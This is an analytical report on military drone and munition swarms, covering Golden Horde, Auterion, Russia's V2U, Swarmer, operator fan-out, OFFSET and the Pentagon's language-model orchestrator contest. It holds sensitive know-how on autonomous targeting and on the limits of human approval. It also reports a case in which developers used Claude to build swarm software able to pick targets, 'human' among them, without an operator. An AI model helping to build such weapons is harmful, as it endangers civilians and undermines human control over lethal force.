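In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real drones and up to 14 simulated aircraft flew four missions. According to DARPA (2019), earlier drones went back to their last programmed mission when they lost contact, while these drones adapted their plans together. But the targets and threats were virtual, and the real drones had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to use the software. DARPA scaled down the simulated threats to match, but coordination may still have been easier than it would be at full speed,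 because slower aircraft cover less ground while the group agrees on a plan.

In a test of the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme on December 15, 2020, an F-16 released two Small Diameter Bombs fitted with radios, processors and seekers that home in on GPS jammers. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) reported that the bombs made contact with each other and detected a jammer. They compared it with priorities that a planner had loaded before the flight and jointly selected two more important targets instead. A software loading error prevented the new target locations from reaching the bombs' navigation systems, so both bombs hit a preset failsafe location.

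Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, reports that the updates failed to pass between the weapons. But according to the laboratory, the radio link worked and the fault was inside the bombs, between the part that made the joint plan and the part that steered. The two bombs missed the targets they had jointly selected. The failsafe location is also a default that people have to set before launch, since a falling bomb can't turn back as a drone can and has to land somewhere.

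Four bombs took part in the second test, on February 19, 2021. AFRL reported that they identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck at a coordinated time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Weapon Swarming Project Fares Better in Second Test* noted that the Air Force did not say what the targets were.

In the last test, on May 25, six bombs from two aircraft shared a radio network with a ground station. According to AFRL (2021), the station sent the bombs a new high-priority target while they were in flight, and two bombs attacked one location at the same time. A similar message could presumably direct bombs away from a target, but the laboratory did not list that among the test's objectives.

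The bombs could choose only from approved plays, which are group behaviours that start when set conditions are met. The laboratory's first announcement called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed rules and an approved list of plays, but a weapon can follow strict rules and still pick its own target. AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* gives a better reason: the bombs attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator selected while planning the mission. Whether the target that appeared in February met this condition depends on how narrowly the planners had defined the group.

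Before the last test, the Air Force had cancelled flights with decoys and decided to move the work into simulation. It had no plans to put the technology into service on this bomb. Three tests with 12 bombs show that weapons can divide targets in flight, but that is far too few to estimate how often they would fail.

### Five drones against a tank

Auterion, an American software company, has applied similar ideas to small drones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration on a farm in Maryland. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives took off and formed a V. Their operator viewed a working Cold War tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five points on the picture, lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. Each drone then followed its own patch of the picture. The five drones flew the last 200 metres on their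 own and hit the side of the tank one after another.

The drones were semi-autonomous, because the operator had chosen the tank and the points to hit. The software kept the formation, steered the final approach, and would have followed the tank if the tank had moved. The lead drone provided the picture, but nothing in the account suggests that it gave the others orders.

Auterion had already taken part in a test with live explosives on January 8, 2026, when small drones destroyed three inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding in Florida. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that four drones took off and that one, the "leader", guided the other three to their targets. Auterion (2026) mentions three strike drones and no leader. It says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attack, while the software handled navigation, formation,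 spacing and terminal guidance. A defence official did not say whether or how the drones had used AI. The "leader" may have supplied pictures, as on the farm, or assigned tasks.

Auterion's groups have been far smaller than the hundreds of drones that its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says the design can support. Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* a test with 20 drones in Hawaii in November 2025 and another in Munich a month later with ten drones from three manufacturers. By August 2026 Auterion had also controlled two groups of 11.

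A Pentagon trial in June 2026 is more informative because some of the drones made a mistake. The trial was a round of Swarm Forge, a competition between 27 companies, including Auterion, and the drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, and human commanders refused. A defence official, who did not name the companies responsible, thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota pickups in a desert.

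A second drone with the same training could easily have had the same blind spot and confirmed the error, as in the valley example. The location should have been much easier to check, because software can compare a vehicle's coordinates with a boundary without recognising the vehicle. A simple rule could therefore have blocked these proposals before a person saw them. The commanders' refusal is good evidence that human confirmation can stop a mistaken attack. Judging how reliably it does so would require figures that the official did not give, such as how many proposals the commanders reviewed and how many wrong ones they approved.

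The same official said that no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon wanted. The Russian state media outlet Sputnik reported in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) that the Pentagon had announced work in November on software to let one operator control a mixed group of machines.

### Missiles in a queue and drones with coloured wings

Some weapons in service use a much simpler arrangement. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, describes Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which is more than 20 years old. When several are fired together, the first attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. This resembles the fixed order in which C, D and E each counted vehicles from the north, and it can fail in the same way. The article describes no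 exchange of information between the missiles and gives no results, so Brimstone is at best a borderline case of coordination.

Russia's V2U attack drones follow a fixed order but also observe one another's attacks. Each drone's wings are a different colour, which marks its place in the order. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next most important. If the orange drone detects that the red one has missed, it attacks the red drone's target instead. The drones can therefore share the result of an attack without using radio.

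The queue can break if a drone loses sight of the one ahead of it. If smoke hides the red drone from the orange one, the orange drone may behave as if it were first and attack target 1, which the red drone is already attacking. A yellow drone following the orange one also moves up a place and attacks target 2, so no drone attacks target 3. In a longer queue, the same error could shift every drone behind the break.

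Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025. That May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a specialist who works closely with the Ukrainian military, reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. They formed a circle, apparently using their wing colours to recognise one another, and dived towards people at a market and vehicles near a Nova Poshta delivery depot. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes the same event as an attempted strike and mentions coloured markings on only one of the drones.

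At first an operator could fly a V2U by hand. The drones that Ukrainian military intelligence described in June 2025 contained a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. By September, Beskrestnov had examined a third drone without a modem and concluded that the V2U no longer had a communication channel, according to Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. Without a channel, there is no link to jam, and an operator cannot call off an attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by an American research institute, concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous and that Russia has continued to develop its use despite civilian casualties.

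It is hard to tell whether the attack in Velykyi Burluk was a mistake. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have failed to distinguish civilian from military targets, or that its developers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them. Later evidence gives some support to the second explanation. Beskrestnov said in 2026 that object names in data from downed Russian drones included tanks, cars and locomotives, and that the Russians had trained a network to recognise Nova Poshta, according to *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), which relayed his remarks for the Russian state broadcaster RT. But the analyst Rob Lee thinks Russian target recognition still makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), so both explanations may be partly right. The coloured wings would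 not help in either case, since they only determine which drone attacks which target.

The evidence that V2Us coordinate is weaker than the evidence that they choose their own targets. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the drone can select targets with AI but did not address coordination. CSIS also relies on Ukrainian technical analysis, so it is not an independent check. Wreckage can show that a drone had a computer and no modem, but not how seven drones behaved in the air. Russia also has a reconnaissance version. Ukrainska Pravda's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025) quotes Beskrestnov as saying that the most important question is how it interacts with the attack version.

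### Small groups in Gaza and Ukraine

Israel is widely credited with the first combat swarm, which it used in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. The Straits Times reports that it is unclear how those drones communicated, so nobody can apply Kallenborn's test of whether the information one drone shares affects what another does. It is also unclear whether the drones themselves attacked anyone they found.

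Alex Fink, the US chief executive of the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer, told AFP (in a report carried by The Standard) that the company had been deploying early swarm technology in combat in Ukraine since April 2024. In one mode, the software brings several drones to an area, and human pilots then control the attack manually. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the technology could not yet be trusted to decide what counts as a valid target.

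In the clearest example, a group of one scout and two bombers has a single operator, who finds a target with the scout. The bombers then attack it automatically. This arrangement had its first reported success in September 2025, according to The Straits Times, so the earlier missions that Fink mentions may have used simpler functions. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) write that such software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, given its location, payload and chance of survival. An auction between C, D and E would weigh similar factors. The operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack, they write. They also report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions, or about 110 a day since April 2024. This figure comes from the company. It does not separate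 missions in which drones exchanged information from those in which the software only helped a single drone navigate, or show how many attacks hit the right target.

Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves less for the machines to decide. Its drones find their own way to a set area and circle there, communicating by radio, until they are ordered to strike targets that the operator has identified. A National Guard operator quoted in The Straits Times said it was highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones sent individually. This first-hand account is useful, but it includes no figures.

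A newer Ukrainian system, multi-drone control, divides the work in a similar way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on November 6, describes its use for delivering cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only for the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but the ministry does not say whether it also received more drones or crews. In Auterion's demonstration, by contrast, the machines flew the last part alone.

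Most of the more autonomous attack drones seem to have operated alone. Auterion's chief executive says drones with the company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that they were still acting alone there. That may change, because thousands of drones planned for Ukraine will be able to run Auterion's swarm software (Janes, 2026). In Salon, the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe describes a Russian strike in July 2026 on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians. People had chosen the station as the target area, and the drone's software picked the exact point to hit. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine used a drone in Crimea that chose its own targets without a radio link, though Ukraine had not mass-produced it.

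### Newer Russian, Chinese and British systems

In April 2026 the Russian state corporation Rostec announced tests of attack drones that share target data. According to Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), one operator can control up to ten Supercam drones. When one drone finds a target, it sends the information to the others, and they strike together. Rostec says onboard software can also set the order of attack and choose which drone will assess the damage. These are a manufacturer's claims in state media. If they are accurate, the system resembles the joint attack in Gillen's simulations and shares its weakness, since one drone's mistake could send the whole group at a false target. That risk depends heavily on whether the other drones check the target before they strike, which Rostec does not address in the announcement.

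*Перегрузка ПВО на 400%*, an article on the Russian site Mail.ru, claims that groups of 20 to 30 drones divided scouting, decoy and attack roles in February 2026 and overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 percent. The article does not explain how the overload was measured. Five months later, the head of Ukraine's electronic warfare directorate said Russia had not yet achieved swarming.

Small teams are also trying to build such software. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) summarises a case from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). A group of Russian developers, probably freelancers, used Claude to write a system that would let drones share information and keep operating after some were lost. A small language model would decide whether a drone should attack, observe or return. The system could select targets without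 an operator, and one of its target categories was "human". Anthropic blocked the accounts. It could not verify the developers' claims of state funding, and the case includes no evidence that the system was used in combat.

The Chinese evidence is thinner. TV Azteca's *Así operan los poderosos enjambres de drones autónomos, resistentes a interferencias electrónicas* (2026) reproduces a social media post about China's Atlas system, in which one vehicle supposedly controls nearly 100 drones that can get into formation in the air. As with the robot wolves, moving in formation does not show that the machines share information about targets or divide an attack among themselves.

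Mediafax's *Noul război* reports an eight-week British trial in which the army and its research laboratory controlled eight drones as one group. In June, British, American and Australian troops used up to six drones at a time to search assigned zones. In September, the American company Lockheed Martin tested a defensive swarm that adjusted its formation to block an approaching swarm. Lockheed says the formation held even when some drones briefly lost their connection. That result is useful for keeping formation, but a group that has to agree on targets would depend more on its radio links.

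### Are swarms overrated?

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped" because they make a good science-fiction story. He compared the fascination with them to obsessing over the italics button in Microsoft Word. Navigation, target selection and the final attack can be automated in a single drone, and improving them would help every drone an army has.

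Many supposed swarms are also just large numbers of drones. In *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins* (2026), Artem Veselov argues this about Russian raids with hundreds of Shahed drones. The drones generally follow assigned routes, and no public evidence shows them redistributing targets after losses. Some may relay radio messages, but this alone does not mean they coordinate their attacks. Veselov also cites Operation Spiderweb, whose 117 drones relied on 18 months of human planning.

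Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads Ukraine's electronic and cyber warfare directorate, says in Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, that Russia launches hundreds of drones at once. After flying 200 kilometres, he says, they do not arrive together, which gives the defenders time to react. He also says that swarming software exists but is "not combat proven yet".

This is consistent with Swarmer's 100,000 missions because Pavlenko uses a narrower definition of a swarm, in which AI coordinates several drones to strike without an operator's involvement. Swarmer's operators confirm the target, so its groups do not meet that definition, though they meet Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's, which allows for an operator. The V2U is harder to reconcile with Pavlenko's claim, because the version without a modem has no operator after launch. If Beskrestnov's account is right, Russia has used at least a simple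 swarm by Pavlenko's definition. Film of one V2U taking over a target that another had missed would help to establish whether it has.

Small coordinated groups are already useful, which is the best reply to the sceptics. Veselov accepts that Swarmer's drones can divide roles and respond to losses, which a salvo on fixed routes cannot do. Fink and Westlake argue that without such software somebody has to manage every drone separately, which slows decisions. But Veselov considers groups of three, eight or 25 drones far from the hundreds that would matter strategically. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because radio networks are hard to extend. Fink and Westlake also warn that autonomy can speed up the consequences of bad information.

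Azhnyuk and Fink both sell drone software, so each has a commercial reason to emphasise a different part of it. The simulations compared coordinated drones with an equal number of uncoordinated ones on the same task, but none of these accounts does. The war therefore provides reasonable evidence that coordination lets fewer people operate more drones, but little evidence that it makes attacks more accurate.

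### The systems compared

| System | What the machines shared | Who chose the target | What the machines decided | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | Messages among all the drones | No attack described | Formation and adjustment to losses | Fair for flying together: official account, filmed by a television crew |
| CODE, 2018–2019 | Sensor information and plans | A person set objectives; unclear for targets that appeared later | Search, division of tasks and new plans after losing contact | Fair: real flights, but virtual targets and slow aircraft |
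| Golden Horde, 2020–2021 | Target information and timing | People, before launch or through an update in flight | Priorities, division of targets and time of impact, within approved plays | Fairly good: real drops and an admitted failure, but only 12 bombs |
| Auterion's tank demonstration, 2026 | The lead drone's picture, sent to the operator; other data unclear | The operator, who marked five points | Formation and the last 200 metres of flight | Fair: a journalist watched, but the company staged it |
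| Brimstone salvoes | Nothing described beyond an order of attack | Unclear from the published account | Which target matches each missile's place in the order | Weak: a brief press description without results |
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: widely repeated, with few details |
| V2U, from 2025 | Position and results, by watching coloured wings | Apparently the drones | Target, order of attack and replacement after a miss | Good for onboard autonomy, weak for coordination |
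| Swarmer, from 2024 | Location and mission data | The operator | Routes, roles and which drone continues the mission | Fair that armies use it; weak on results, which come from the company |
| Pasika | Radio messages, contents unclear | The operator | Route to the area and circling there | Limited: the maker's description and one user's praise |
| Multi-drone control, 2026 | Data through a common control interface | No attack; the operator chose the delivery area | Routes and collision avoidance | Fair for cargo: an official account without a comparison group |
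| Supercam, 2026 | Target data from the drone that finds the target | Unclear | Order of attack and damage assessment | Weak: the maker's claims in state media |

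## How does one person command many machines?

The number of machines one person can command depends mainly on how much attention each machine needs. In Swarmer's Ukrainian groups, one person directs three drones. Rostec claims ten for each Supercam operator, and Auterion's chief executive talks of hundreds. These figures are hard to compare because launching a hundred drones at a marked target is much easier than approving a hundred separate attacks.

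### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably unattended, and interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person then needs to set it working again. Fan-out is neglect time divided by interaction effort, plus one. If a searcher such as B can fly its route for nine minutes and then needs a minute of instructions, one person can run ten such machines, with nine flying while the person instructs the tenth. A drone steered by joystick has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

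A higher fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. If a robot stops at every obstacle, halving its speed doubles the time until the next stop, but the robot covers no more ground before stopping. A robot that accepts orders in formal logic might work alone for hours, yet writing those orders could take more time than the robot saves. Extra robots are also useless when there is no work left for them, so a third robot doesn't help if there are two targets that need one robot each.

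Interaction effort also tends to grow with the size of the group. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as commands. They think understanding the robot's situation probably limits fan-out the most. An operator who switches from one robot's camera to another's has to work out where the second robot is and what lies beside and behind it. Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but it may choose badly. For example, if it ranks robots by lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will keep returning to the top of the list even though the operator should abandon it.

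Researchers disagree about whether the fan-out formula overestimates or underestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with people in which the two most common versions gave too high a number. These versions do not separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and the wider that gap, the fewer robots the operator manages. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, which relies on mathematics and simulation, reports that the largest manageable team is never smaller than the fan-out and is sometimes larger. Its simulated robots also surveyed an area much faster when the operator chose which to serve next by a better rule than first come, first served.

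Both findings could be right, because a robot that sometimes has to wait can still add to a team's output. This argument applies better to surveying than to attacking. A two-minute wait only delays a survey, but a target may drive into a village while a drone waits two minutes for permission to attack.

### How many attacks can one person approve?

Suppose each machine needs one decision every ten minutes, and each decision takes the operator 30 seconds. Each machine then works alone for 570 seconds in every 600, so the fan-out is 570/30 + 1, or 20. An operator with 20 machines would have no time left to drink, answer a superior or look again at an unclear picture.

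The practical limit is lower, because requests rarely arrive in turn. If they arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator looks at one. The last column shows how far a vehicle at 36 kilometres an hour would travel during that wait.

| Machines | Share of the operator's time in use | Average wait | Distance travelled |
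|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds | 150 metres |
| 16 | 80% | 1 minute | 600 metres |
| 18 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 1,350 metres |
| 19 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds | 2,850 metres |

With 20 machines, the queue tends to keep growing. Attacks may also produce requests in bursts. If 20 machines reach a depot together and each finds a vehicle, the last request waits nine and a half minutes.

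An operator with 40 machines has 15 seconds for each decision, and one with 100 has six. Operators who take 30 seconds leave the extra machines circling, so they are under pressure to hurry. The log records an approval whether the operator made a real check or pressed "yes" out of habit, so the change from one to the other isn't visible. The Patriot operator who accepted the computer's classification of the Tornado had approved the shot in this formal sense.

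Designers can reduce the number of decisions an operator makes instead of the time each one takes. If the operator approves a target and software then sends five drones at it, one decision covers five machines, and it could cover 100. But if the operator wrongly approves a bus as a target, all five drones attack it. Software can also reject some requests before a person sees them, as it did in the Swarm Forge trial with proposals to attack pickups outside the permitted area. This gives the operator fewer requests to review without making each approval cover more machines.

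If each machine sends one attack request every ten minutes, one operator can handle at most 20 machines, so a larger force needs more than one person to share the authority. They could divide it by group, with each operator commanding some of the machines. Two operators could then handle up to 40, but they would need a rule for a vehicle that both groups have found. They could instead divide it by function, with one person making target decisions and another managing routes, batteries and faults. The first person would then see every proposed attack and could notice that two of them concern the same vehicle, but could still handle only 20 machines.

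### Search munitions and changing numbers

Carretta, Warfield and Patzek (2009), in *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*, compared managing such weapons by hand with managing them with help from an automatic controller that coordinated them. Participants handled 4, 8 or 16 munitions and completed nine trials for each combination of number and control method. The munitions were of the same general kind as in Gillen's and Dunkel's simulations, but here the researchers studied the operators.

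The share of targets hit did not depend on the control method or the number of munitions. Efficiency was lower under manual control and fell as the number of munitions rose. Participants also had a higher workload under manual control and rated themselves less able to make several munitions strike at once. Automation thus saved time and effort. The steady hit rate is reassuring about the operators' ability to reach real targets, but it doesn't show how often they would have caught a false one.

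The number of machines can also change during a mission, as drones crash, run out of power or pass to another operator. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the effort. People often rated the same number of drones as harder to watch if the previous clip had contained a few more drones, rather than the same number. When the number changed by eight or more between clips, this effect faded, but people were less accurate if the number had risen.

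Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that spotting a missing drone is a job for software, and their groups of 16 and 18 participants were small. Their result is still relevant to dividing authority by group. If one of two operators drops out and the other takes over all the machines, the number that operator controls suddenly doubles, and the first approvals after the handover may be the least reliable. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to set a universal limit on swarm size, because the largest manageable swarm varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

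### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) tested how one person can command many machines, using real robots. Its final exercise was in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an American army base with a training town of streets and concrete buildings. Two teams sent small drones and ground robots to explore the town and secure important targets. The robots carried no weapons. Printed tags represented hostile fighters, bombs, civilians and pieces of intelligence, and robots "neutralised" some of them with a Bluetooth signal. Some tags could disable the robots, also by Bluetooth.

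In one team, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the town as a model on a table. The commander could start a plan the team had prepared or call a single tactic, such as observing a building from all sides. Software then chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle found its own route. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

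The commander's workload was estimated every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. About 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) crossed the threshold for overload. The share was 16 percent in the first 35 minutes of the November 16 session, when the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles. Important visitors were watching that day, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

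Network failures and unreliable software also contributed to the overload. The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting its system with 30 simulated vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software's choice of vehicles and had to pick every one by hand. Once, the commander had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. At other times, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and the commander kept assigning tasks while "flying blind".

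These failures show why the simple fan-out formula can mislead. A network fault can make every machine need attention at once, and an enemy with a jammer could cause such a fault when it chose. A group that one person can handle while the network is working may then be far too large.

The evidence that one person can command about a hundred robots is also limited. Only two commanders took part, and both had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system. Their headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, although watching the swarm was probably one of the heaviest demands. Stress seems to have raised some of the other workload estimates. The tags were easy for cameras to read, and the researchers accept that a system with more recognition errors might burden the commander more. They measured workload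 rather than the quality of decisions about targets. The exercise is good evidence that an expert can keep about a hundred cheap robots busy, but it does little to show that the same expert could properly check a hundred proposed attacks.

The commander also had help from other people, who changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed on the commands. For the second team, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists a commander, an operator, a health engineer and a field operations officer, with eight or nine more people in support. That team's commander watched the situation and decided what to do next, and the operator turned those decisions into tactics on a laptop. The split between these two roles follows the distinction between command and control quite closely.

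In one example from the second team, the operator set the opening moves of a mission with nine tactics and 14 marks on a map, such as search areas and routes, which is very little input for a large swarm. But errors in position and sensing often kept the ground robots from engaging hostile tags or entering buildings, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. Its experience provides little evidence of how much attention an assault would have required.

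The first team also tried a division by group. On the last day, its two commanders split their part of the town into western and eastern halves. The western commander, the only one wearing sensors, never reached overload and felt that the workload had fallen. The eastern commander felt that it had risen, because the two had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary. By the end, both were sending vehicles to the eastern side and had to coordinate aloud. Repeated network failures make this a poor test of whether the split helps, but similar trouble at the boundary would be expected if a launcher sat between two operators' areas.

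### Plays and delegation

The OFFSET commanders controlled large numbers of machines mainly by giving orders to groups. Julie Adams, who led the workload study, compared the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments, according to engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024).

*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes this method and its main alternative. In sequencing, a person gives each robot its own task and then adjusts the timing so that the tasks fit together. With a playbook, the person selects a coordinated plan, or play, that programmers have already written, fills in details such as the place and time, and starts it. The person can also delegate, keeping direct control of some of the play's tasks and leaving the rest to the robots.

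Suppose the five machines have a play in which A and B search an area, C approaches whatever they find, and D and E stay in reserve. The operator draws the area on a map and sets a time limit. Under sequencing, this would take five orders and many corrections. With delegation, the operator could leave the search and the flying to the machines but keep the decision to attack. Most of the Ukrainian systems with an operator divide the work in roughly this way, as did Auterion's demonstration against the tank.

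With a play, people do much of the thinking before the mission, when they can test the plan and argue about it. That makes the group's behaviour easier to predict, as with Golden Horde's approved plays. But programmers have to foresee the situation. If refugees set up camp in the search area after the play was written, the machines will react to the camp only if the play contains a suitable rule or someone intervenes. Young and Kott suggest that an operator can start with a play and redirect a single robot when necessary, but each such exception requires effort that the play was meant to save.

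Delegation also depends on what else the operator is doing. In Young and Kott's example, an infantry platoon clears a building and leaves three to five robots to guard it. The soldier in charge of the robots has moved on with the platoon and may be in a firefight. A fan-out measured at a quiet desk would be far too high for that soldier.

### Human command and machine control

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American research institute, extends this division of labour from a handful of robots to a whole force. A human commander would state what the force should achieve, and control software would propose which of many small crewed and uncrewed units should do it. According to a later Hudson Institute summary, a force made of many separate pieces is expected to adapt quickly and look confusingly complex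 to an enemy.

The proposal resembles the central and hierarchical models of control, with a person above the planner. It also fits the armed forces' own definitions, since the software is given no authority to set goals. But planning can shape a decision as much as a formal order does. Software that offers a commander three plans has already discarded the rest, just as a targeteer who puts forward one target disregards others. If all three plans send weapons past the same hospital, choosing among them gives the commander little control. The commander would need the ability and the time to ask for a plan with a different limit.

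CSBA explored the idea in a series of wargames, in which human players commanded and a "Controller" handled control. According to INFORMS (2019), a society for operations researchers, the Controller was a set of simplified rules with some of the properties of an AI, but not a true AI. It was meant to help people explore what they would want from a real controller.

Games like these can show how commanders behave when a machine does the detailed planning, for instance whether they accept its plans or keep trying to change them. They can't show whether software would plan well in a real battle, because the organisers decided in advance how the stand-in would perform. A real controller could misread an order, work from a false track or lose contact with half the force. The OFFSET trials had many more problems like these, which caused some of the trials' heaviest workloads.

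### The Pentagon's search for an orchestrator

Playbooks and maps still require the operator to learn a set of menus. Software built on a language model could instead accept orders in ordinary speech. On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The prizes total up to $100 million. The software has to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for many kinds of vehicle.

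Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then directed the autonomous warfare group, said people should be able to command machines as they already command other people, in plain language that sets out effects, constraints, timing and priorities. He also wanted the human to keep a clear understanding of what the system was doing and why. These aims can conflict, because a short spoken order is easy to give, but if it starts forty different tasks, it is hard for the person who gave it to keep track of them.

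The contest proceeds in rounds, or "sprints", of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one drops out. According to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times, the first round involves only software. Later rounds add live vehicles and information sharing about targets, and finally cover a mission from "launch to termination". The competition was supposed to take six months. It was apparently still running in November, when ExecutiveGov reported that the department would publish the results once it ended. Evaluators are testing the entries live and judging, among other things, whether they reduce the operator's workload. Until the results appear, the public has no basis for saying that any entry does.

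On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Owen West, the director of DIU, and Senior Chief Max Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who described the orchestrator as placing the operator "at the center", are preparing the command through an interim effort called Project Agincourt. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives October 1, 2027 as the target date and notes that the command is still a concept. Its commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of the planned budget powers may need new legislation.

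Despite its name, this command would be an organisation of people, and it would sit well above the level at which an operator directs a swarm. Its main task would be to get autonomous systems into use quickly across the armed forces. It would not decide who approves an attack by C in the valley. The part of the plan most relevant to that operator may be the new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare, because the best results so far came from commanders who had spent years with their own system.

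### OpenAI's part and Scout AI's demonstration

Two of the entries the Pentagon selected for the contest included OpenAI technology. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory and said that two of its partners had chosen to build its open-source model into their bids. A diagram in one bid, led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, placed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines. Another company in that bid, Noda AI, supplied the program that would coordinate the drones.

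Some defence officials, alarmed at the prospect of chatbots in weapons systems, also said that generative AI should translate orders without controlling how drones behave. This seems workable because some orders leave a translator almost nothing to decide. For example, one of the Pentagon's sample orders, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", specifies a direction, a distance and which groups of uncrewed boats should move.

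The boundary between translation and targeting is much less secure for an order such as "destroy the launcher by the bridge". If there are two launchers near the bridge, the translator has to pick one or ask the operator. The coordinates it writes down determine which crew the drones attack, even though its makers gave it no authority over targets. If the operator instead taps one launcher on a map and says "destroy this", the translator doesn't have to choose. A rule about which company's software does what therefore cannot guarantee that translation stays separate from targeting, because that depends on how the operator identifies the target.

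Scout AI, an American defence company, has demonstrated a system that gives language models a larger role. A large model interpreted the order and assigned tasks to smaller language models on the vehicles, which interpreted those tasks in turn. A small model on a drone might be able to adapt its task if the link to the large model fails. But the order is interpreted twice before any vehicle moves, and the person who gave it may see only the first interpretation.

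### From plain language to machine tasks

Commanders give orders in natural language, such as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's example "take that hill", but a machine ultimately needs mathematical instructions such as coordinates, times and thresholds. Language models have made it easier to translate one into the other, but they can't recover a detail that the commander never decided.

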